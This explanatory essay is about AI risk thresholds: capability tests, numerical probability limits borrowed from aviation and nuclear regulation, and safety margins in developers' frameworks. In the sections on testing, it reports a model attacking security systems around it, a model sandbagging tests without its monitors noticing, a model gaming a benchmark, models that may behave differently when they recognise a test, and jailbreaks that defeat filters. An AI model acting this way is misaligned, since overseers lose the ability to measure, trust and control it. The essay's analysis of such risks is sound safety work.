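Capability thresholds are an attractive stand-in for risk because lacking a dangerous ability is a more reliable protection than refusing to use it. No prompt can elicit an ability the model doesn't have, and a thief who copies the weights doesn't get that ability either, unless someone adds it through further training.

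The premises are rarely certain, though, and writing the argument in terms of probability shows what it leaves out. If H is severe harm to which the model contributes, then

P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + P(not C) × P(H | not C)

where P(H | C) is the probability of harm if the model has the capability. The argument treats P(C) and P(H | not C) as zero, or near enough. To take some invented figures, testers might leave a 5 per cent chance that the model has C after all. Say the probability of harm over a year is 2 per cent with C and 1 in 10,000 without it. The total is then about 0.0011, or 1 in 900, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the chance that the testers were wrong. A capability threshold gives no help in deciding whether 1 in 900 is acceptable.

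It is also hard to establish both premises at once. Google defines its critical misuse levels partly by expected harm, so the first premise is almost true by definition, because a model that adds severe expected harm in one of these areas has reached the level. But no test measures expected harm directly, so Google has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Capability thresholds were meant to avoid that sort of estimate. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity describes an ability testers can look for, which makes the second premise easier to check, but a model might do severe damage without that ability.

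### Harm by another route

The first premise fails if nobody listed a particular path to harm. Google's levels cover the "main foreseeable paths", which leaves out the unforeseen ones. Developers also remove paths they did foresee. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had removed persuasion, even though its first framework had a Critical threshold for a model persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act. OpenAI said persuasion needs remedies from society as a whole. That may be true, but it would be equally true of pandemics, which OpenAI still tracks.

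A threshold can also miss harm in an area that is on the list. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* warns that AI might make human hackers far more capable before it automates their work, and a threshold worded in terms of automation could miss this. OpenAI's wording gives automation only as an example of removing bottlenecks, so the company could count such a boost as meeting the threshold, but its tests may well focus on automation. The commentary does not express much concern about misuse in general, because it predicts that small-scale misuse will come to light before large-scale misuse, in time for a company to withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers.

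The risk that a model causes harm by itself depends on its inclination as well as its ability. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test in which a model facing very hard tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of tests when run without its usual safeguards. Astra, which is rated Critical and is a much better hacker, never tried. Ranking the two models by capability would therefore put them in the wrong order for this danger, although Astra's result in one set of tests doesn't show how it behaves elsewhere.

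### What the tests don't bring out

The second premise is that the model lacks the capability, but testing can only establish that the model didn't show it. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for Astra's release, describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down. Astra scored 63 per cent, below the indicative threshold of 80 per cent, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 per cent. Without that adjustment, Astra's safety training would have made it look less knowledgeable than it might be.

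The result of a capability test also depends on how long the test runs. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, and gave it no hints. It succeeded after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The version it attacked turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against that release.

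A model could also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this in tests without its monitors noticing. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it gives little indication of whether Astra is inclined to do so. Still, the ability makes any low score weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability being tested.

Tests can also overstate a model's capability. Astra got full marks on a public test of hacking skill, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the vulnerabilities during training. In a protein-design test that OpenAI is retiring, early versions of Astra inferred the number of correct answers from the name of a software setting.

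In its governance framework of May 2026, OpenAI adds that some tests can help to rule out a capability, but that passing them doesn't prove the model has it. This makes sense when a test measures a skill that the capability requires but that isn't enough on its own. Even then, failing the test is evidence that the model lacks the capability only if the model performed as well as it could and had the tools it needed.

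Google accepts that outsiders may try much harder than its own testers to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, so it says its tests must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than it does at speeding that research up. It can therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence.

### Slight help for many people

Capability tests usually measure how much one model helps one user, but a benefit too small to detect in such a test can matter across millions of users. If a type of attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts without a model's help and twice in 10,000 with it, the model would cause ten extra successes over 100,000 attempts. A trial with 100 volunteers in each group would almost certainly record no successes, and the testers would conclude that the model made no difference.

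OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity partly addresses this, since it is about attackers working on a larger scale. Google considers how widely it will release a model when it assesses residual risk, but it requires that assessment only for models that have reached a level. A model just below every level could therefore go to a billion users without a residual risk assessment. Google could reply that its critical misuse levels refer to expected harm, which already depends on the number of users. That reply works only if its testers consider the number of users when they decide whether a model has reached a level, but the early warning evaluations concentrate on what the model can do.

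Using models at scale also makes it harder to tell which model or system has the capability being assessed. Google expects any acceleration of AI research to come more from systems of models built into its working methods than from a single model. Testing each model separately could miss what the models do together.

### "Shown to reach" and "cannot rule out"

Tests seldom show conclusively whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so a great deal depends on what the developer assumes by default. A developer can treat a model as below the threshold until there is proof that it has reached it, or as above the threshold until there is good reason to rule that out. If testers think there is a 40 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer would treat it as below the threshold under the first rule and above it under the second.

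In Google's framework, the level for accelerating AI research applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up progress, so the speed-up has to happen first. But the tracked level for stealth applies as soon as Google can't rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 also leaned towards caution, because a model could keep the lighter safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

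The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence people should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. He thought a manufacturer should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. By this reasoning, "cannot rule out" is the right rule for weapons of mass destruction, because a miss could kill thousands of people, while a false alarm would cause some delay and irritate customers.

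Taken literally, however, the rule would apply to every model, because no developer can completely rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Developers must mean that they can't rule it out with enough confidence, but the phrase leaves the required level of confidence undefined. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had. That is cautious, but without a stated level of confidence, an outsider can't tell whether the company has applied the rule consistently.

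### Astra's move to Critical

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a model moving from one standard of proof to the other. After a few days of internal testing, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. OpenAI began pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and it introduced monitoring wherever Astra acted as an agent, including in training.

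A Critical rating calls for a halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that rating, but had not yet done so. OpenAI then partially stopped development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI cited both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for the slowdown.

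It is debatable whether this satisfied the framework. OpenAI requires extra safeguards for models it forecasts will become Critical, but the framework doesn't make clear whether the halt applies to them too. The controls of 7 August were also arguably the specified safeguards, in which case work that met them could continue.

On 1 September OpenAI stated that Astra met the threshold. The main evidence was the browser trial and a similar one in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to gain full control. Tests by an outside laboratory, Irregular, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT‑5.6 Sol, but it had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A model can meet the definition in either of two ways, and OpenAI's description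 of Astra matches the first, which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A browser and an operating system are arguably not "many", but OpenAI chose the higher rating, and overrating a model's capability is a safer mistake than underrating it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, having judged its safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI applied different standards of proof to Astra's other abilities. In biology, Astra scored above the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, and OpenAI "precautionarily" treated it as High, while noting that laboratory studies might lead it to revise that classification. In AI self-improvement, Astra solved 78 per cent of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. This was below the indicative threshold, and OpenAI concluded that Astra does not reach High. It did not apply the same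 precaution there, although it describes all these results as lower bounds.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can apply before AI speeds that research up. In its 2025 policy, the higher of its two thresholds in this area covered AI that fits about two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year, whether the speed-up was actual or projected. Anthropic changed the wording in version 3.1, in April 2026, and again in version 3.4, in July, but the current threshold still covers both observed and expected acceleration.

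On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It said it based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

The finding concerns an expected speed-up in AI research, not what any existing model can do, so it doesn't fit the three-line argument. The same evidence would have left Anthropic below the threshold under Google's rule for acceleration, which counts only a speed-up that has already happened. Anthropic's rule gives earlier warning, which matters because by the time records prove that AI has sped up AI research, the company may already have built more dangerous models. But the rule relies on the company's own forecast, which outsiders can't test as they would test a model. A developer could stay below the threshold simply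 by predicting slower progress.

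## Numerical limits on the probability of harm

Capability thresholds do not specify how likely a disaster must be before a developer should hold a model back. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and factories treat a design as safe enough only if the estimated probability of an accident is below a numerical limit set in advance.

### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known limit comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sorts failures by how bad their effects would be and gives each class a maximum probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, has these limits:

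| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

British regulators worked out the last figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. All such faults together should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so the regulators assumed that there were at most 100 ways for the systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

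10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit of one in a billion thus applies to each type of catastrophic failure, and an aircraft may have many. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure of a given type over 30 years.

The FAA does not rely on the calculated probability alone. If one broken part could bring down the aircraft, the agency normally rejects the design, however unlikely the break is. A calculated probability below one in a billion is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. The agency considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, including their software, it accepts disciplined development methods, with more rigour where a malfunction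 would do more harm. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement excludes software faults. The requirement therefore applies mainly to parts that wear out or break, which are the parts of an aircraft least like an AI model.

### Nuclear plants and factories

In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals as a fraction of the risks people already faced. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The same fraction applies to deaths from cancer. Accidents killed roughly 1 American in 2,000 each year at the time, so the first goal was about 1 in 2 million a year. Cancer killed about 1 in 500 each year, so the second was about 1 in 500,000 a year. Many in the industry had argued for 1 per cent.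 According to an NRC staff paper, the policy statement was not a regulation, but it influenced decisions about which improvements to require at existing plants.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses an upper and a lower limit on the risk of death. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it treated a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year for the public, or 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, as intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups. Between the limits, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

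Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that several other regulators also use a limit of 1 in a million. They think most regulators reviewed and copied the limits of other industries or countries. Copying is a weak basis for the number, though it means people have lived under it for decades.

All these limits apply to the risk each individual faces, so they show little about how many people might die at once. If each of a million people faces a 1 in a million risk of death a year, the result could be one death a year on average, or a single accident once in a million years that kills all of them.

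### How the limit falls as deaths rise

Regulators deal with this by setting a separate limit for accidents with many victims, which they draw as an F–N curve. N is a number of deaths, and F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many. HSE set one point on such a curve: an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Engineers often extend this point into the line F = 0.01/N, which makes the limit ten times stricter for ten times the deaths. The Netherlands has used a steeper line for hazardous sites, F = 0.001/N², which makes the limit a hundred times stricter for ten times the deaths.

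| Deaths in one accident | British line, per year | Dutch line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

The slope expresses a value judgement. When risk is exactly at the British limit, accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000 people cause about as many deaths in the long run as accidents that kill between 10 and 100. At the Dutch limit, the larger accidents cause only about a tenth as many deaths as the smaller ones, so the Dutch rule treats a death in a large disaster as worse than a death in a small one.

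Countries and industries disagree widely about what probability of harm is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths. The limits ranged from 1 in a million per year, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion per year, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland.

HSE's point at 50 deaths is close to California's threshold for catastrophic risk, but HSE also limits how often such an accident may happen, whereas California requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". If the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm means 2,000 deaths, the British line would allow such an event at most once in 200,000 years and the Dutch line at most once in 4 billion. Neither country drew its line for a product used worldwide, so these figures show only how demanding a numerical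 limit might be.

### Safety integrity levels

A regulator can also limit how likely a safeguard is to fail, instead of how likely an accident is. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, does this with four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as the emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, the level depends on how likely the system is to fail when needed. For a system that works continuously, it depends on the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

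| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the tank will burst unless a shutdown system reacts. If the owner will accept one burst in 50,000 years, the system may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which puts it at SIL 3.

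The standard also covers software, where such figures are much harder to establish. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What AI developers offer instead

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set no maximum probability of catastrophe in their main safety frameworks. Google refers to "expected harm", which is a related idea, but gives no figure for it. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a model *could* cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely this was. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft has defended qualitative thresholds as flexible while the science is still developing.

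xAI went furthest towards a numerical standard. An early draft from February 2025 (xAI, 2025) had a placeholder of "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical virology, beside expert virologists' average score of 22.1 per cent. By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) contained two "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a system. The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its rate of dishonesty also had to be below 50 per cent on MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to lie and compares its answers with those it gives when asked neutrally.

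Both criteria are limits on test scores, and neither gives a probability of harm. The first resembles the probability that a safeguard fails when needed, and a figure of 1 in 20 would fall within SIL 1, the weakest level. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-20 chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer. To calculate a probability of harm, xAI would also need to estimate how many people would try and what they could do with the answers.

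The MASK criterion is even further from a limit on harm. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the test has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. That is a little harsh, since a model that lies readily is harder to supervise, but nobody knows how to convert a dishonesty rate into a probability of catastrophe. Even as a standard of honesty, a limit of one half on that rate would be hard to defend.

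Neither criterion appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. The company now commits to estimating the probability and severity of harm and applying a safety margin before it accepts a risk. This is closer in principle to what the FAA and HSE do. However, xAI publishes neither the limit nor the size of the margin, so outsiders can check less than they could under the old version, when they could at least have run MASK themselves.

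### Proposals for risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI want developers to adopt *risk thresholds*, which are limits on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. A threshold might require that a model not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They don't specify the figures and think regulators would have the most legitimacy to set them.

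They recommend using these limits mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company decides a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. It estimates that ten groups a year will attempt such an attack. Of the groups that try, 1 in 10 obtains a pathogen, 1 in 100 of those grows it, and 1 in 100 of those releases it effectively. A group's chance of success without the model is therefore 1 in 100,000, and the chance that any of the ten succeeds in a given year is about 1 in 10,000. The model may at most double this probability. If it helps only with growing the pathogen, the company should set its capability threshold at the point where the model raises the success rate for that step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50.

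The limit gives testers a specific size of improvement to look for. But the result depends heavily on the other estimates. If 100 groups make the attempt instead of ten, the same help adds ten times as much risk. According to the paper, governments are likely to know more than AI companies about how many such groups there are.

The paper's case for risk thresholds rests partly on consistency. A company can apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds might allow far more risk from one than from the other. Setting the limit early also makes it harder for a company to decide, once the model is finished and customers are waiting, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

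But a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. The paper suggests having a different assessor judge each step of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate. A company could also satisfy the limit by dividing its risks into smaller categories. If it applies a limit of 1 in 10,000 to each of ten categories, it may be accepting a total risk of nearly 1 in 1,000. American rocket launch regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which kept the total about the same and removed any doubt about how to add up the parts.

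The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers do not understand well how AI systems work or why they fail. Koessler and colleagues therefore conclude that risk thresholds should, for now, inform decisions but not determine them. For example, an estimate above the limit might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. Koessler and colleagues would give the thresholds more weight as the estimates improve.

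Murray and colleagues (2025) have since developed a method for making such estimates. They break an attack into steps, estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, and use benchmark scores to judge how much a model changes those odds (described in Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Researchers have applied the method to nine cybersecurity risk models. Its assumptions are visible, so critics can challenge each one. The most doubtful step is probably converting a benchmark score into an attacker's chance of success, because there is little evidence from real attacks to support it.

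Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single figure can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. They also see no agreed way to combine different risks into a judgment about a whole model. For instance, it isn't clear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

### Three billion clean trials

A developer can check a modest limit without these uncertain estimates by running a system many times and counting the failures. The number of trials needed grows quickly as the limit gets stricter.

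Suppose each trial is independent and fails with probability p. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

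| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | About 60 | 1 minute |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that flight software fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy of a program that only just met this requirement would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

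They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. Using data from six programs and assuming that the early trend would continue indefinitely, they found that testers would still need between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, to find the last bug that had to be fixed.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with some belief and revises it as evidence comes in. If the tester starts with no view and the software runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only one half. To have an even chance of running for a billion more hours without failing, it must first have run for a billion hours without failing. A tester can claim more only if they had good reason for confidence before the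 test began.

A developer's track record gives some reason, but not much, to believe that the probability of harm from its next model is very low. If all n products of a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the probability that the next one will fail is 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 12 after ten successes. The formula is probably too pessimistic for a developer that knows a good deal about its new model, but that knowledge would have to be extraordinary to bring the probability down to one in a billion.

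AI developers have one advantage over the engineers of 1993, which is that they can run many copies of a model at once. A large company may be able to run three billion short prompts. But a person or another program would still have to judge all three billion answers without missing a dangerous one. The trials would also have to be independent and representative of real use, which is harder to achieve than running enough of them.

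### Attackers and new versions

A valve fails through wear, but an attacker can look for the moment when a failure would do the most damage. Suppose a filter on an AI model fails for one in a billion prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. Three billion trials without a failure could support that estimate. If somebody then finds a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, and posts it online, the filter may fail nearly every time for everyone who copies it. The original estimate was correct for ordinary users but had little bearing on the people the filter was meant to stop.

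Developers can hire people to attack the model during testing, but this still doesn't provide the statistics needed to estimate the probability of harm. A thousand variations on one trick aren't independent trials, and nobody can randomly sample the tricks that people will invent next year.

In its 2025 framework, xAI acknowledged that a model might change its behaviour, intentionally or not, if it could recognise that it was in a test environment. Even a large number of trials without harm would then mainly show how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

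The 3/n rule also holds only if the product stays the same, but developers keep updating their models and connecting them to new tools. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a system. To be as confident after the repair as before, a tester would need another long run without failures. Evidence from an earlier version of an AI model is still relevant, but only to the extent that the new version is similar, and nobody has a good measure of that similarity.

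Testing safeguards separately can establish a very low combined failure rate only if they fail independently. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts, all three will fail together once in a billion. Testing each one would take only about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is easy. But when programmers combined independently written versions of software, the versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. The combination was more reliable than a single version, but by much less than multiplying the failure rates suggested. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates. AI safeguards may be even more likely to fail together, because a jailbreak that gets past a model could well get past a filter built from a similar model.

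### What rough numbers can still do

These arguments show that tests alone cannot establish that a frontier model's risk is below one in a billion, but other numerical limits can still be useful. Tests can readily check a limit of 1 in 1,000 on some kinds of accidental failure. Littlewood and Strigini also insist that very strict requirements are not meaningless just because nobody can verify them. Such requirements can still guide a designer's choices.

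Rough estimates, even inaccurate ones, also make disagreements easier to see. Two executives may both call a risk "low" when one has 1 in 100 in mind and the other 1 in 100,000. Once they write down their figures, they can ask whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the strength of the safeguards or something else.

The usual worry about a numerical estimate is that people will trust it too much, especially when the company that produced it wants to release the model. This is a serious objection to using a low estimate to justify release, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis may be far larger than the risk it reports. It is a much weaker objection to treating a high estimate as a warning. If a company's own staff, who have strong incentives to be optimistic, put the yearly probability of a disaster with 1,000 deaths at 1 in 500, their estimate would be 200 times the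 British limit. Even if they had overestimated the risk by a factor of 100, it would still be too high.

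## Margins for error and ignorance

An engineer who expects a bridge to carry at most 40 tonnes may design it to carry 80, a safety factor of 2. Builders have probably always added spare strength, but putting a number on it is fairly recent. Hansson traces the term "safety factor" to 1858, and in the 1860s a German railway engineer recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. Engineers often set a separate factor for each way a structure might fail, such as bending permanently or cracking after years of use. They use a fixed gap where a ratio makes little sense, as with the minimum distance between aircraft.

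Hansson counts safety factors among four principles that engineers in many fields use. Another is inherently safe design, which removes a hazard instead of guarding against it. For example, a builder might use fireproof materials instead of keeping flammable ones cool. A third, negative feedback, makes a system shut itself down when a part fails or the operator loses control. A dead man's handle, for instance, stops a train if the driver falls asleep. Finally, engineers use several independent barriers, so that one still works if another fails. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. Hansson says that, by the usual probability calculations, the waste would not need all these barriers. They are there in case the copper fails in a way nobody included in the calculations.

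### What the spare strength is for

Hansson lists five problems that a safety factor should cover: higher loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways it could fail, and mistakes in the design.

Engineers can use probabilities to describe how loads and materials vary, but they usually have the least data on the extreme cases that matter most. Suppose the load on a bridge averages 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 20. Two common probability distributions, the gamma and the lognormal, might fit the records equally well. The chance of a load above 150 tonnes is 1 in 79 under the gamma and 1 in 63 under the lognormal. For a load above 200 tonnes, the chances are 1 in 29,000 and 1 in 6,300. Above 300 tonnes, the two chances differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and no realistic amount of data would show which distribution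 is right.

The other three problems are errors in the engineer's knowledge or work, and they explain why a low probability estimate doesn't by itself make a structure safe. Say an analysis puts a bridge's yearly chance of collapse at 1 in a million. If 1 in 1,000 such analyses contains a serious mistake, and a bridge with a mistaken analysis has a 1 in 100 chance of collapse, the overall chance is about 1 in 90,000. Refining the original estimate would barely change this, but a stronger bridge might survive the mistake. Nobody knows how often such analyses are wrong, so engineers add strength without being able to calculate how much they need.

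A safety factor protects only against the kind of failure it was calculated for. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940, could easily carry its traffic, but the wind made its deck twist until it broke. Likewise, a wide margin on a test of hacking ability would not protect against a model that is dangerous in some other way.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set the most exact margin in any of the main AI frameworks. Anthropic measured it in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. It wanted its tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

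If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should give a warning from 100 units onward. A model at 99 units would get no warning, but the next test would come by 396 units, well short of 600. The remaining gap allowed training to continue while staff ran the tests. Anthropic also planned to test every three months, because fine-tuning and new tools can make a model more capable without a larger training run.

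The sixfold buffer was difficult to turn into a test score. To test whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help, Anthropic chose tasks easier than actually doing this, such as writing a simple program that spreads between poorly protected computers. The warning level was success on half the tasks. Anthropic called this a conservative choice that implemented the buffer, but gave no calculation showing that a model at that level was a factor of six from danger.

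When Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, it called a precise buffer "an aspirational goal". Instead, it asked staff for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results, and for a case that the model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve the tests. Better tests may well justify the longer interval, but a longer interval calls for a wider margin, and Anthropic no longer specified one.

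### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) aimed to test the company's models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It promised "an adequate safety buffer" but did not say how large. By Anthropic's reasoning, tests that far apart would need a buffer of more than sixfold in effective compute.

Google now sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical capability level, to catch a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. It may also raise the alert threshold if the model is still far from the critical level. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the threshold. It doesn't publish the size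 of the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level.

Google's tracked levels have a different purpose, because they concern less severe harm. Reaching the tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons will probably give some warning before the critical level, but Google has no tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a further margin. If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model as having reached it and applies the matching safeguards. An alert can lose its value if it goes off for one model after another, because it then doesn't show how much closer each has come to the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks and Gemini 3 Pro set it off again, according to the same report. Gemini 3.1 Pro did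 too, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. In each case Google found that the model had not reached the critical level.

Google's alert for biological and similar weapons went off for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but not for Gemini 3 Pro, although the newer model did better on some biology tests. Google had revised its framework in between and considers the new alert better matched to real-world harm. That may be correct, but without published figures nobody outside the company can tell how much the margin changed.

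### The EU's safety-margin clause

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask developers to define measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Developers must also apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

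The margin must be "appropriate" and allow for three sources of doubt. A model may become more capable after its assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to bring out everything the model could do. Safeguards may fail because somebody gets around them or switches them off. This margin is broader than Anthropic's buffer or Google's alerts, which mainly guard against a model reaching a threshold between tests.

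The Code gives no figure for the margin, but in setting one, developers should consider how accurate similar assessments have been. A company whose earlier forecasts of test scores had been up to 12 points too low, for example, would have good reason to allow at least 12 points. Before release, the developer must give the EU's AI Office a report describing its margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

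### Where to set an alert

Suppose a developer thinks that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test. The test may understate a model's ability by up to 10 points, models improve by 5 points a month, and the developer tests them every three months. The alert should then be at

80 − 10 − (5 × 3) = 55

A model that scores 54 doesn't set off the alert. Its true level might be 64, and three months later it might be 79, so the next test would come just in time.

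But it would leave no time to prepare. If the safeguards take two months to build, the model could pass 80 before they are ready, so the alert needs to be another 10 points lower.

| Situation | Calculation | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 80 − 10 − (5 × 3) | 55 |
| Safeguards take two months to build | 80 − 10 − (5 × 5) | 45 |
| Progress doubles | 80 − 10 − (10 × 3) | 40 |
| Progress doubles, tests every six weeks | 80 − 10 − (10 × 1.5) | 55 |

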